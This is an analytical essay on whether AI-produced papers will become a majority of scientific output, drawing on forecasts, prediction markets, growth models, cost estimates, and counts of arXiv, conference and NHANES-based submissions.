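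*When AI Meets Science (2026)* tries to separate papers that apply AI methods from papers that only use AI terms. It finds that other domains have a separate body of work that develops or discusses AI methods, but the life and health sciences do not. A keyword count may therefore track real use more closely in medicine than in some other fields. But even a perfect count of papers that use AI methods would include the astronomers' paper, and it would leave out the agent's if the agent used ordinary statistics.

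The panel's forecast is bold. To go from 3% to 25%, or from 2% to 30%, in eight years, the share would have to grow by 30% to 40% a year. Over the previous 37 years, the share in these three fields grew by about 6% to 7% a year, but growth had sped up by the end of that period, so the long average is not a fair guide to the near future. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* counts about 80,150 AI-related publications in the natural sciences in 2025, roughly 26% more than a year earlier. If the total number of natural science papers increased by about 5%, the AI-related share rose by about 20%. At that rate, 3% in 2022 would become about 13% in 2030, well below the panel's median. However, the two counts use different definitions, and one year may not be typical.

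The rule for deciding the outcome also has a weakness. The panel's organisers will use a new edition of the original study if one appears, and otherwise repeat the study themselves after January 2031. The list of keywords is not public, so they might have to build a new one, and including terms that barely existed in 2022, such as "coding agent", could change the result by several points.

Murphy and colleagues also asked the panel a question more closely related to AI producing research. They described three possible worlds at the end of 2030 and asked how likely each was. In the "rapid" world, autonomous researchers finish in days, weeks or months what used to take years. In the "moderate" world, research teams use autonomous laboratories with human assistants, and the resulting inventions improve on what exists. In the "slow" world, AI is only a little better than in 2025. The average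 expert gave 23% to the rapid scenario and 28% to the slow one, which leaves about half for the moderate. Economists in a separate survey gave rapid progress 14% on average and moderate progress 47%, according to Futurism's *Cloudy Forecast*. Nobody asked the experts whether AI would produce most papers, though that would be easy to imagine in the rapid world and quite possible in the moderate one.

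### Crowds and markets

Metaculus is a website that collects and combines people's probability forecasts of future events. One of its questions asks for the total number of journal articles, which is needed to calculate AI's share of them. *How many scientific journal articles will be published in the following years?* had only four forecasters in January 2025 and five in a later snapshot, which appears on the page of an older question by Tamay (2019). The five forecasters' median predictions are 4.39 million articles in 2028, 7.32 million in 2038 and 11.8 million in 2048.

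Those figures imply growth of about 5% a year, almost exactly the rate before AI could have had much effect. Either the forecasters gave AI little thought, or they expected journals to limit how much they publish. If the total in 2028 were 4.39 million articles, AI could produce the majority only if people published fewer than 2.2 million, far fewer than they do now. Because there were so few forecasters, the numbers are best read as an extension of the earlier trend.

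Other questions on the site are about when AI will first reach some milestone in publishing. Metaculus' *Will a paper with an AI as an author be published* covers the three leading machine learning conferences, NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR, and has a deadline of the end of 2027. In June 2026 its 118 forecasters gave a probability of 63%, down from 80% in an earlier snapshot. Kalshi ran a real-money version with an earlier deadline, *Will a paper with AI as an author be published in 2025?* (2025). It would have resolved to Yes if one of the conferences had published a paper listing an AI as an author, with preprints excluded, but it resolved to No.

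Such a question, like any count based on author lines, depends mostly on publishers' rules about authorship. It would resolve Yes if a single paper listed an AI as an author, even if people had done most of the work.

Questions about journals have the same limitation. Metaculus' *When will an AI-written paper first get published* (2022) covers the 50 highest-ranked scientific journals. In August 2025 its 23 forecasters had a median of September 2028, and the middle half of the distribution ran from December 2025 to June 2033. Metaculus' *When will a computer program be listed as an author* is about the *Annals of Mathematics*, one of the most selective journals in the subject. In January 2025 the median was May 2030, but forecasters gave a 9% chance that it would not happen before the end of 2099. They probably doubted that the journal would ever list a program as an author, more than they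 doubted that computers could do the mathematics by then.

The forecast closest to a claim that AI will produce most scientific output is a bet on AI research. Manifold's *Will AI Research Be Mostly Autonomous By June 1 2027?* is a play-money market, but its creator also has a $1,000 wager on the result with Geby Jaff, founder of the company Archivara, who took the Yes side. Three judges are to review the top 20 AI research papers published in December 2026 and decide how each was produced. The market resolves to Yes if at least ten pass.

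To pass, a paper must come from an agent that received a single high-level research goal and then did everything from the literature review to the write-up. A person may approve, reject or slightly redirect the work at natural stopping points, but the main requirement is that their whole contribution fit into "fewer than 10 short natural-language instructions". A paper fails if a researcher steers Claude Code every few minutes, catches its errors and redesigns the experiments, even if the agent did 80% of the typing. Most passing papers would be AI-executed, because a person may supply the question. But the standard is much stricter than that category needs, since it would exclude the work of the mathematician who guides a system through hundreds of prompts.

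In late March 2026 traders gave Yes an 11% chance. The rules do not specify how to choose the "top" papers, and at that time only one of the three judges had been named. The market's creator also trades in it, but the judges will decide the result. A No would be weak evidence about papers in general, because the best 20 papers of a month are probably the ones on which people spent the most effort, and agents might be writing most of the thousands of others.

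### How the methods compare

Demonstrations are the best guide to what agents can do now. Hall and Cowen wrote about software that people could already use, whereas the panel answered its question before the advances that Krammer dates to late 2025. But people publish the run that worked and seldom say how many failed, so a demonstration shows that something is possible, but not how often it succeeds or how much work it takes.

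Forecasts from timelines can account for models that do not exist yet, which matters for any date several years away, but they tend to come from people with a stake in the answer. Kaplan, Clark and Amodei all helped found a company that sells AI to researchers. 4 gravitons raises the possibility that Kaplan was promoting it, without claiming to know. A stake does not make them wrong, and they see unreleased models before anyone else. The larger problem is that they forecast only what AI will be able to do. Estimating how many papers it will produce also requires a forecast about researchers and journals.

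The panel is useful because it shows how much informed people disagree and why, but its experts have been too cautious about what AI can do. In late 2025 the median expert expected the best score on a set of hard programming problems to reach 33% by the end of 2030. Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached that score soon after the survey closed. In the same wave as the question on AI-engaged papers, the experts gave AI a 10% chance of solving, or substantially helping to solve, one of the Millennium Prize Problems by the end of 2027. About 14 months later, in November 2026, one of Anthropic's mathematicians proved one of them, the Riemann hypothesis, with Claude's help, as ABC News reported. Simply raising the 30% figure to correct for this caution would be a mistake, because that figure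 depends on what authors put in their abstracts as well as on what AI can do.

Markets and crowd forecasts have the clearest rules, and their participants have some reason to be accurate. But clear rules often require narrow questions, and few people have answered the narrow questions on this subject. The 11% on Manifold is somewhat useful as the opinion of people who read the criteria, but it carries less weight than a price in a large market and is more than eight months old.

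### Which forecasts assert a majority

| Forecast | Degree of AI involvement | What it is about | Deadline | Asserts a majority? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hall | AI-executed | Papers that one academic could write in a year | None | No |
| Cowen | AI-executed, at a reader's request | Whether individual papers are scarce | 2027 or 2028 | No |
| Kaplan, in *Quanta* | Autonomous or nearly so | Quality of papers in theoretical physics | About 2029 | No |
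| LEAP | None required | Abstracts that contain an AI term | 2030 | No |
| Metaculus, AI author | Any, if an AI is in the byline | One conference paper | End of 2027 | No |
| Manifold, Yes side | AI-executed, with very few instructions | The top 20 AI papers of one month | December 2026 | At least half |

Jaff's side of the bet is the only forecast that puts AI's share at half or more, and it covers 20 papers in the field where experiments are easiest to automate. Clark's forecast implies something close, since most papers in that field would be autonomous if AI research ran without people and the results became public. He makes no such claim about chemistry or medicine, and computer and information sciences account for only 14% of the world's papers.

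Hall's remark is the easiest to mistake for a forecast that AI will produce most papers, because "thousands" of papers a year is far more than any academic writes today. A small number of people working at that rate could outproduce a whole discipline. His remark doesn't address whether they would, or whether anyone would publish the results. None of these forecasts gives a probability that AI-executed and autonomous papers will make up more than half of all peer-reviewed papers in any given year.

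## The argument for an AI majority and its arithmetic

Hall's "thousands" of papers and Clark's automated AI research would lead to an AI majority only if several other things were also true. Written out, the argument has six premises:

1. AI can produce papers of publishable quality.
2. The papers cost little to produce.
3. People will want to produce papers this way, in large numbers.
4. This holds in most fields.
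5. Journals or repositories will take the papers.
6. Human-led output will not grow as fast.

If all six hold for long enough, AI-produced papers will outnumber the rest. "AI-produced" here means AI-executed or autonomous unless a wider definition is given, so AI-edited and AI-assisted papers count as human-led.

### What follows if a premise fails

If AI papers are not good enough to publish, AI could still produce most manuscripts and perhaps most preprints, but not most peer-reviewed articles. The trend in quality supports the argument. In *Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research*, Yamada, Lange and colleagues (2026) report that The AI Scientist wrote better papers with each newer generation of language model, as scored by an automated reviewer they built. They judged that none of the three manuscripts they sent to a 2025 workshop met the standard of the main conference, but the system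 that wrote them ran on models that are now well out of date.

If good papers stayed expensive to produce with AI, organisations would reserve it for questions that justified the cost. AI might then make important discoveries while writing a small share of the papers.

Demand is harder to predict. In *The Economics of AI in Academic Research*, Frechette (2025) applies the law of demand, which says people want more of something when its price falls. He applies it to time, which is what research mainly requires of most researchers. AI cuts the time needed to find, understand and reuse papers, so he expects demand for research to surge and more research to be produced to meet it. Frechette runs a company that makes an AI research tool, and his argument is based on the time it takes to read papers, not to write them. The law also predicts only the direction of the change, not its size, which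 determines whether AI would produce a majority of research.

*A Visionary Look at Vibe Researching* (2026), which discusses AI-executed research, gives a more direct reason to expect extra papers. An idea too boring to justify six months of work might justify a weekend. Once everyone produces more, the output that counts as a productive year also rises, which pressures researchers who would have preferred to write less.

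Hall's later essay *AI is already 10x-ing academic research. How do we get to 100x?* describes an effect in the other direction. He thinks a competent, ordinary empirical study no longer impresses anyone, because anybody with a laptop can produce one. If hiring committees come to agree, each extra paper will help its author's career less. But universities still count papers, so researchers will probably still feel pressure to publish even after ordinary papers lose their prestige.

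If AI works in only a few fields, it would have to write many more papers than those fields now publish to produce most of the world's total. Suppose AI wrote every paper in computer and information sciences, which accounts for 14% of the world's papers, and none elsewhere. The field's output would have to grow about sixfold to match the other 86%. The AI Scientist does only computational experiments, but Anthropic points out that coding agents can also do social science analyses.

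Even there, Hall sees a limit in what he calls "the supply of usable variation in the world". Many social scientists rely on natural experiments, in which some places adopt a policy before others and researchers compare them. Hall points out in *The 100x Research Institution* that computing power can't create more of these experiments.

If journals refuse AI papers, the AI share of articles stays low however many manuscripts agents write, though repositories might still take them.

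The last premise fails if human-led output keeps pace with AI output. *Behind the Paper Explosion* (Li, Niu and colleagues, 2026) divides credit for each paper equally among its authors, so the number of papers equals the number of authors multiplied by the average output per author. In computer science from 2010 to 2025, nearly all the growth in papers came from the number of authors. Universities cannot double the number of researchers every six months, so human-led output could match fast growth in AI papers only if each person wrote many more papers. AI assistance could make that happen, and AI would then contribute to nearly every paper without producing most of them.

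### When a majority would arrive

Let A be the number of AI-produced papers made public in a year and H the number of all other papers. The AI share is

S = A / (A + H)

and AI has a majority when A is greater than H. Suppose A grows at a constant continuous rate gA and H at gH. A continuous rate is the natural logarithm of the yearly growth factor, so 5% growth a year is ln 1.05, or 0.049. Doubling every year is ln 2, or 0.693, and doubling every six months is twice that, 1.386. Starting from A0 and H0, the numbers after t years are

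A = A0 × e^(gA × t) and H = H0 × e^(gH × t)

Setting the two equal and rearranging gives

e^((gA − gH) × t) = H0 / A0

and taking logarithms of both sides gives the time to a majority:

t = ln(H0 / A0) / (gA − gH)

If AI starts in the minority and gA is no greater than gH, it never catches up.

If AI produces 1% of papers, an illustrative figure and not an estimate, there are 99 other papers for each AI paper, and ln 99 is 4.595. If A doubles every six months and H grows 5% a year, AI reaches a majority after 4.595 / (1.386 − 0.049), or about 3.4 years. If A doubles every year instead, it takes about 7.1 years. A 99-fold increase takes between six and seven doublings, so the date depends largely on the doubling time.

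| Starting AI share | A doubles every six months | A doubles every year |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 3.4 years | 7.1 years |
| 20% | 1.0 year | 2.2 years |

The two starting shares could describe the same literature. One forecaster might count only AI-executed and autonomous papers and find 1%, while another also counted AI-assisted papers and found 20%. If both counts doubled every six months, the forecast dates for an AI majority would be 2.4 years apart, and if both doubled every year, they would be 5.0 years apart. Lengthening the doubling time from six months to a year delays the date by 3.7 years from a 1% start and by 1.1 years from a 20% start. The definition can therefore change the date as much as the doubling time does.

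Under the loosest definition, some fields may already have an AI majority. *Almost every biomedical paper now uses AI* (Monnerat, 2026) reports an estimate by Holzwarth and colleagues that 52% of open-access biomedical papers in 2024 showed signs of LLM-assisted writing or editing, and 77% in 2025. Their method cannot distinguish a grammar correction from a discussion section that a model wrote.

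When AI papers double every six months, the growth of human-led output has little effect on the date of an AI majority. Baker and Powell (2024), in *Scientists around the world report millions of new discoveries every year*, put growth in papers since 1980 at 8% to 9% a year. Using that rate instead of the 5% assumed here would move the majority from 3.4 years away to 3.5. Human-led output can also shrink. One count of indexed articles fell from 2.98 million in 2022 to 2.77 million in 2023, according to Pesquisa FAPESP's *Drop in number of scientific articles published worldwide* (2025). If human-led output fell by 7% every year, the majority would arrive after 3.1 years. If it suddenly doubled, perhaps because of AI assistance, the majority would arrive only about six months later.

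An AI majority would come later if AI papers grew more slowly. If they started at 1% of all papers and grew 20% a year while human papers (H) grew 5% a year, AI would need about 34 years to reach a majority.

### From manuscripts to published papers

The formula gives a date for published papers only if A and H count published papers. Applied to manuscripts, it needs an adjustment for acceptance. If journals accept a fraction a of AI manuscripts and a fraction h of the others, the AI share of what they publish is

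aA / (aA + hH)

Suppose AI produces 900 of 1,000 manuscripts and humans lead the other 100. If journals accept 30% of the human-led manuscripts but only 3% of AI's, they publish 30 human-led papers and 27 AI-produced ones, so AI's share is 47%. Because AI's acceptance rate is a tenth of the human-led rate, AI would need more than ten manuscripts for every human-led one to reach a majority of published papers. At the growth rates in the first example, the lower acceptance rate delays that majority by ln 10 / (gA − gH), which is 1.7 years if AI manuscripts double every six months and 3.6 years if they double every year.

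Persistent authors can overcome much of this disadvantage by sending rejected manuscripts elsewhere. If each journal decided independently, a manuscript with a 3% chance at each would have a 26% chance of acceptance somewhere after ten attempts, and one with a 30% chance at each would have a 97% chance. Of the same 1,000 manuscripts, journals would publish about 236 by AI and 97 by people, so AI would account for 71% of the published papers. That share is too high for this example because a weak paper tends to fail for the same reasons everywhere. Even so, the gap in acceptance rates per submission overstates the gap in the proportion of manuscripts eventually published.

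Limited journal space does not by itself keep the AI share down. Jiang (2025), in *Tenure Under Pressure*, simulated 30,000 business academics submitting to 100 journals. When AI increased submissions, adopters gained at first, but then acceptance rates fell sharply overall. If a lack of space halves both a and h, the AI share in the formula stays the same. With a fixed number of places, AI's papers could even displace human-led ones.

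Acceptance rates are already falling. Springer Nature handled 2.3 million submissions in 2024 and published 482,000 articles, or 21 per hundred submissions, according to Knowledgespeak's *Springer Nature reports growth in open access and AI-powered publishing enhancements*. In 2025 submissions grew by more than 30%, according to *Springer Nature’s 2025 Annual Report shows increased impact and value* (2026), and the ratio fell to 17 per hundred. The decline began before agents could write papers. CAUL's *Asking the harder question* draws on four large publishers' answers to an Australian body that negotiates for university libraries. It reports that one publisher's submissions grew by 12% a year over a decade, while its articles grew by 7% a year. Those rates would lower a 30% acceptance rate to about 19% over the decade.

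The calculation depends on whether editors reject AI-written manuscripts more often than human-written ones, which none of these figures measures. A venue that bans purely AI-written papers tries to set *a* to zero, but it succeeds only if it can recognise them.

### What three million papers would cost

Three million papers a year is close to the low end of estimates of the world's output. If AI added that many to a human-led total of about the same size, it would produce about half of the combined total, close to a majority.

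Jeff Clune, one of the researchers behind The AI Scientist, estimates that the system costs about $140 per paper, according to Scientific American's *An AI-authored paper just passed peer review. The scientific community isn’t ready*. At that price, three million papers would cost $420 million. At $1,000 each, they would cost $3 billion. *FARS* (Tang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar cost to the higher figure, $1,120 per paper, for a system that wrote 166 machine learning papers without human intervention. That system finished a paper about every two and a half hours on a cluster of 160 graphics processors. At that rate, about 860 such clusters running all year could produce three million papers. CAUL puts world output in 2025 at roughly 5.5 million articles. Matching that would cost $770 million at $140 per paper, or $5.5 billion at $1,000.

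These sums leave out most of what makes research expensive, and they count papers that nobody would publish. Of the 140 FARS papers that volunteers reviewed, 16 had an average rating at or above the acceptance threshold, so the cost per paper that met it was about $9,800. Three million papers of that standard would cost $29 billion. Even that figure may be too low, because 14 of the 16 had only one reviewer.

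The calculations also leave out the cost of data and laboratories. The sleep study would have to pay for wrist sensors and visits to 40 schools, while machine learning research has no such expenses.

Checking can cost far more than the agent's work. Hall estimates that an agent could extend his earlier study of voting by mail for about $10, while a skilled graduate student would need two days and cost $1,040. If a person spent two days checking each of three million papers, the checks would cost $3.1 billion and occupy about 24,000 people full time. Authors could avoid most of that cost by barely reading the papers, as the SODA authors did.

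Many governments and companies could afford a few billion dollars, so the calculation shows that an AI majority is possible, but not that anyone would want to pay for it. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) warn in their survey of AI in publishing, *The Emerging AI Paper-Review Arms Race*, that lower production costs do not establish that AI has caused an increase in submissions. The developers of FARS, for example, put all 166 of its papers on their own website but submitted only a small, human-checked subset to arXiv.

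### Why growth must slow

The formula assumes constant growth rates, which cannot last. If AI wrote 35,000 papers this year, about 1% of the world total, and the number doubled every six months, AI output would pass human-led output at about 4.1 million papers a year. Five years later, AI would be writing 4.2 billion papers a year, about one for every two people alive. At $140 each, that year's papers would cost nearly $590 billion.

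Growth will slow when something other than writing becomes the bottleneck, such as data, journals' willingness to accept papers, or the time of the people who direct the agents. If an agent takes over all the analysis and drafting, and these take 80% of a researcher's time on a paper, the researcher can write five times as many papers, not a hundred times as many. Hall, for example, had expected AI to make his lab smaller, but found that each project still needed someone to supply ideas and judgement. He now has more than ten research fellows overseeing their own copies of Claude.

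Whether AI papers become the majority depends on whether their growth slows before they outnumber the rest, and early data are a poor guide to that. Suppose AI's output starts at 35,000 papers and will level off at a million, about a fifth of the total. On a standard S-shaped curve, it would reach 127,000 after a year, compared with 140,000 if it doubled every six months without limit. Few counts of AI papers are accurate enough to tell the two curves apart, yet only unlimited doubling would produce a majority. Forecasters can also expect a limit too early. People once thought the expansion of science itself was unsustainable, as Powell (2024) recounts, but the number of papers kept growing.

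### Switching to AI

The arithmetic so far adds AI papers to an unchanged number of human papers. But researchers may instead let an agent do the work on papers they would have written anyway. Each such paper adds one to A and subtracts one from H.

Suppose a field publishes 1,000 papers a year and AI produces ten of them. If people keep writing the other 990, AI has to produce at least 991 for a majority, which nearly doubles the field's output. If researchers instead have AI produce papers they would have written themselves, AI has a majority once it takes over 491 of them, and the field still publishes 1,000.

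A common model of one technology replacing another assumes that the share S grows at a rate proportional both to itself and to the share still to be replaced:

dS/dt = k × S × (1 − S)

Growth is slow at first, when there are few users to learn from, and again at the end, when few people are left to convert. The time to a majority is ln((1 − S0) / S0) / k, where S0 is the starting share. This is the earlier formula with k in place of gA − gH, so a 1% share with k at 1.337 again reaches a majority in about 3.4 years. The model assumes everyone will eventually switch. If laboratory scientists or ethnographers never do, the share will level off below 100%, possibly below half.

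Several of the premises are easier to satisfy if researchers switch to AI for papers they would have written anyway. Researchers need only want to save time, journals don't need more space, and human-led output falls as AI's rises. AI would have to produce about 3.5 million additional papers to match the NCSES total, but switching half that many would bring it level with human-led output. If AI is credited only with papers that wouldn't exist without it, though, it would have added nothing to the literature.

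Researchers who save time will probably use some of it to write more, so the number of papers would rise somewhat. But AI could come to produce the majority even if that number stayed on its old trend.

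## Whether the growth in papers points to AI

Submissions to some repositories and to the large AI conferences have risen steeply since 2024. Agents writing papers in large numbers would produce such a rise, but so could an increase in the number of researchers, or researchers writing faster. Some fields show little sign of a surge.

### Recent counts

arXiv received 40,363 submissions in September 2026, compared with 20,569 in September 2024 and 9,869 in September 2016. These figures come from Boboris (2026), in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*, an announcement on arXiv's blog. Submissions grew by about 10% a year over the first eight years and about 40% a year over the last two. At the earlier rate, arXiv would have received about 24,700 in September 2026. The other 15,700, or 39% of the total, are growth that the old trend doesn't explain.

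The total rose again in October, to 42,152, according to Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026). arXiv had just limited each person to two submissions a month. If a few people submitting dozens of papers each had caused most of the growth, the limit should have reduced the total, although co-authors could have submitted some of the papers instead. The 4% rise from September may only be seasonal. *Article statistics for 2025* shows that arXiv's computer science papers rose 7% from September to October 2025. They also rose from 8,432 in January to 13,732 in October, so only comparisons between the same months of different years are safe.

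The growth is uneven across subjects. Avasthi (2026) writes that submissions to arXiv's AI category grew more than sixfold in two years. Gault (2026) gives the sixfold increase for computer science as a whole, but this is almost certainly a mistake, because six times the January 2025 figure for computer science would be more than arXiv now receives in all subjects.

Machine learning conferences have grown just as fast. NeurIPS had 9,467 submissions in 2020 and 21,575 in 2025, according to its *Reflections on the 2025 Review Process from the Program Committee Chairs* (2025). Its annual growth rose from 19% in 2023 to 27% in 2024, according to figures compiled by Paper Copilot, and the 2025 total was 38% higher than the 2024 total. ICLR submissions grew by 47%, 60% and 70% in three successive years, reaching 19,797 for 2026, as the forum user root reported in *Record-Breaking Submissions*.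 Some papers are counted more than once because they were resubmitted after a rejection.

| Series | Earlier count | Later count | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| ICLR submissions | 11,672 (2025) | 19,797 (2026) | 70% |
| arXiv submissions, September | 20,569 (2024) | 40,363 (2026) | 40% |
| NeurIPS submissions | 15,671 (2024) | 21,575 (2025) | 38% |
| Springer Nature submissions | 2.3 million (2024) | 3.1 million (2025) | 35% |
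| arXiv high-energy theory, January | 544 (2025) | 617 (2026) | 13% |
| Springer Nature articles | 482,000 (2024) | 539,000 (2025) | 12% |

By October 2026, the main preprint servers for biology and medicine, bioRxiv and medRxiv, had not seen a deluge like that at other archives, according to *How we're approaching AI at bioRxiv and medRxiv* (2026) by openRxiv, which runs both servers. AI-assisted submissions were increasing, but openRxiv gives no counts.

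The number of papers a server posts can also understate the growth in submissions. engrXiv (2025), a preprint server for engineering, declined roughly half of its submissions after an influx of text that "sounded plausibly technical", so a count of posted papers would have left out most of that influx.

### A surge that was mostly a counting error

In February 2026 the mathematician Peter Woit searched arXiv for papers in theoretical high-energy physics and found 780 for December 2024 and 1,192 for December 2025. The increase looked even larger in the first weeks of 2026. In *Looks Like it is Happening…*, Woit (2026) wondered whether AI agents had begun producing large numbers of the field's papers.

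A reader then pointed out that the search dated each paper by its latest version. When Woit counted by first submission, the December figures became 815 and 855, a rise of 5%. January and the first half of February were each up by about 13%. Chang (2026) had Claude Code repeat the searches back to 2018 for *AI analysis on AI impact on hep-th publications*, and most of the doubling disappeared there too.

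The error arises because a search by latest version counts each paper only in the month of its most recent version. When authors revise a paper from last June, it moves from June to the month of the revision. Recent months therefore contain both new papers and newly revised old ones, while earlier months have lost many of their papers. Fowlie (2026) simulated a field that produces about 250 papers every month, each revised once about six months later. The latest month always appears to have a surge, even though output is constant.

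Woit thought the remaining 13% might be real, though the numbers were small. Kevin Zhou, a particle physicist, commented that he had kept a folder of obviously AI-generated papers in his narrow specialty. He found the first in late 2024, and during 2025 the rate rose from one a month to one a week. An increase of that size would barely change the total for a whole branch of physics.

### Output before and after adopting AI

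The best evidence that AI raises output comes from tracking individual authors. *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models* (Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues, *Science*, 2025) analysed 2.1 million preprints from January 2018 to June 2024. About 1.2 million came from arXiv, 221,000 from bioRxiv and 676,000 from SSRN, a repository for the social sciences, law and the humanities. The study excluded the core AI fields so that the boom in AI research would not be mistaken for an effect of AI tools.

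To identify AI users, the researchers took abstracts from before 2023 as examples of human writing and had GPT-3.5, an early ChatGPT model, rewrite them. They compared how often each word appeared in the two sets and used the differences to score later abstracts. Once an author had a paper whose score passed a threshold, they counted that author as an "adopter" from that month on.

They then compared adopters with similar authors who had not adopted, before and after the adoption date. The statistical model compares each author's output with their own earlier output, which removes the effect of lasting differences between authors, such as talent or laboratory size. Suppose an adopter goes from 2 preprints a year to 3, while similar non-adopters go from 2 to 2.2. The adopter's output has grown by a factor of 1.5 and the non-adopters' by a factor of 1.1. Dividing 1.5 by 1.1 gives about 1.36,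 so the estimated gain is about 36%.

| Repository | All adopters | Authors with Asian names at institutions in Asia |
|---|---|---|
| arXiv | 36.2% | 43.0% |
| bioRxiv | 52.9% | 89.3% |
| SSRN | 59.8% | 88.9% |

The arXiv figure covers physics, mathematics, most of computer science and several smaller subjects. For authors with Caucasian names at institutions in English-speaking countries, the gains ranged from 23.7% on arXiv to 46.2% on SSRN. Names and affiliations are a crude guide to someone's first language. Still, one would expect this pattern if LLMs mainly saved people the work of writing in English, in which case many of the extra papers would be AI-edited or AI-assisted.

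AI may have helped with more than wording. After adopting it, authors were 11.9% more likely to cite books, and the works they cited were on average about 0.4 years newer. They may have used AI to find literature, or they may have moved to new topics at about the same time.

Kusumegi and colleagues also found that complex writing had become a misleading sign of quality. Among papers without signs of AI, those with more complex writing were more likely to appear in a peer-reviewed journal or conference, but among AI-assisted papers, they were less likely to. Reviewers' scores for 7,243 submissions to ICLR 2024 showed the same pattern. A rise in preprints may therefore lead to a smaller rise in published articles.

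Kusumegi and colleagues acknowledge that none of this was a randomised experiment. Researchers chose whether and when to use an LLM, and those who were ambitious or short of time may have been the first to try one. The date of adoption is a particular problem because the method can detect adoption only when someone submits a paper. For example, a biologist might finish a three-year experiment and be about to write four papers. If she uses ChatGPT on the first, she is counted as an adopter just as her output jumps, even though it would have jumped without ChatGPT.

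Other errors push the estimate down. Authors who heavily rewrite the model's text go undetected and end up in the comparison group, which makes the two groups more alike. The method also can't identify which co-author used the LLM. The estimates remained positive under other detection methods and thresholds, so some real effect seems likely. But 36% is not an estimate of how much an average researcher would gain from being given an LLM.

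Even taken at face value, the estimate is too small to explain the growth in arXiv submissions. If every author had adopted an LLM after September 2024 and gained 36.2% on top of the old trend, arXiv would have received about 33,700 submissions in September 2026, which is 6,700 fewer than it did. Many authors had adopted one earlier, so the real gap is larger. Some of the gap may come from better models, since the study's data end before reasoning models and agents, and some may come from growth in the AI fields that the study left out.

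### The health survey papers

Matt Spick, the journal editor who keeps receiving near-identical manuscripts, has helped count the similar papers that have been published. These papers use data from the National Health and Nutrition Examination Survey (NHANES), which interviews, examines and takes samples from about 10,000 Americans in each two-year cycle. The data are free to download, and the latest release has more than 700 variables.

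The papers follow a template. Each reports a statistically significant link between one possible cause, such as vitamin D in the blood, and one condition, such as depression. The link comes from a standard regression that adjusts for age, sex and smoking, run on a range of survey years that the researchers chose. *Explosion of formulaic research articles, including inappropriate study designs and false discoveries* (Suchak, Aliu and colleagues, 2025) found 341 such papers in 147 journals. An average of four a year appeared from 2014 to 2021, then 33 in 2022, 82 in 2023 and 190 in 2024 up to 9 October. Research on health databases also grew in general, but far too little to account for this increase.

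The template could supply many thousands of papers, because the 169 predictors and 138 conditions used in the 341 papers allow more than 23,000 pairs. Testing every pair at the usual 5% threshold would yield over 1,100 significant results even if none of the links were real. *Papermills as another challenge to research integrity and trust in science* describes groups that seem to work this way, correlating variables without a hypothesis. When Suchak and colleagues corrected for the number of tests, only 13 of 28 published links with depression remained significant.

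In a follow-up, *Dramatic increases in redundant publications in the Generative AI era*, Maupin, Suchak and colleagues (2025) found 411 papers that repeated the same pairing in the same population. Six papers in one year linked the same dietary and lifestyle score to chronic kidney disease. The number of redundant papers rose roughly 17-fold, from 12 in 2022 to 198 in 2024, while the total number of NHANES papers only doubled, from 2,535 to 5,182.

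Both teams suspect paper mills, businesses that produce manuscripts and sell places on the author list. Suchak and colleagues thought mills might be using AI to extract data, run analyses and draft text. They also noted that 292 of the 316 papers since 2021 had a lead author in China, compared with 2 of 25 before, and suggested that local incentives to publish might be partly responsible. Neither team measured whether AI had written the papers, and Maupin and colleagues say they cannot identify the mechanism from their counts. Some authors may have acted in good faith, using an LLM to enter a field they did not know well enough to notice the competing papers.

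The timing only partly supports the suspicion. The formulaic papers had already increased eightfold in 2022, and nearly all of those must have been written before ChatGPT came out at the end of November. Free software packages for downloading and analysing NHANES data already existed, and a mill could have used them without an LLM. The redundant papers fit the suspicion better, since nearly all of them date from 2023 or later. Given both series, the most likely explanation is that a template and a market for it came first, and LLMs then made the template easier to use.

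The same approach has spread to other datasets. *Journal of Global Health’s Guidelines for Reporting Analyses of Big Data Repositories* describes similar worries about papers based on UK Biobank, a large British health database, and on published estimates of the global burden of disease. Byrne and Stender (2025), in *More science friction for less science fiction*, mention reports that such manuscripts had overwhelmed some journals. These papers are still a small share of the world's output. All 5,182 NHANES papers published in 2024, good and bad, were about 0.15% of the NCSES total for that year.

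### Other causes of growth

Several other things could raise the number of papers, and each would leave different traces.

| Cause | What the data would show |
|---|---|
| More researchers | More authors, with output per author unchanged |
| Journals that charge authors for each article | Growth in those journals, but not on free preprint servers |
| Splitting one study into several papers | More papers per dataset, with overlapping authors and methods |
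| Growth of the AI field | Growth in machine learning, and perhaps losses in the fields that people leave |
| Changes in counting or moderation | A jump on the date of the change |
| AI tools | Higher output per author soon after better tools appear, mainly among people who use them |

The number of researchers usually grows too slowly to double output in two years, though it can grow quickly in a single field, as it has in computer science. Fees cannot explain the rise at arXiv, which charges authors nothing, but they may have contributed to the rise in NHANES papers. Frontiers and BioMed Central, which both charge authors, published 40% of the 341 NHANES papers that Suchak and colleagues found.

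Splitting one study into several papers is harder to separate from AI as a cause of the growth. arXiv's moderators report more "thin papers of narrow scope" and more papers that divide up a single study, according to Gault. Researchers split studies long before LLMs, but each extra paper took weeks to write. If an LLM reduces that to a day, both splitting and AI contribute to the extra papers.

A study could first separate growth in the number of authors from growth in output per author, as Li and colleagues did for computer science. If output doubles while the number of authors rises by 30%, output per author rises by 54%, since 2 / 1.3 is about 1.54. The researchers could then group papers that share a dataset and most of their authors, and count each group once. If output per author rose by only 20% on this count, splitting projects into several papers would explain much of the rest of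 the 54% rise.

Measuring how much of that 20% came from AI would require a comparison group. A university with too few subscriptions to a coding agent could hand them out by lottery and compare how many papers the winners and losers publish over the next two years. Because access would be random, ambition and timing would be about equal in the two groups. The result would apply only to that agent and that kind of researcher. Losers might also buy their own subscriptions, which would make the effect look smaller.

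### What volume alone can prove

Even a perfect estimate of how many papers exist because of AI would not show how many papers AI wrote. Suppose people in a field wrote 1,000 papers a year before AI, and would still write 1,000 a year if AI did not exist.

| What happens | Papers a year | Share that exist because of AI | Share that are AI-executed or autonomous |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents write 1,000 extra papers | 2,000 | 50% | 50% |
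| AI polishes the prose, and people write twice as many | 2,000 | 50% | 0% |
| Agents write 1,000 extra papers and take over 500 of the old ones | 2,000 | 50% | 75% |
| Agents take over 600 of the old papers | 1,000 | 0% | 60% |

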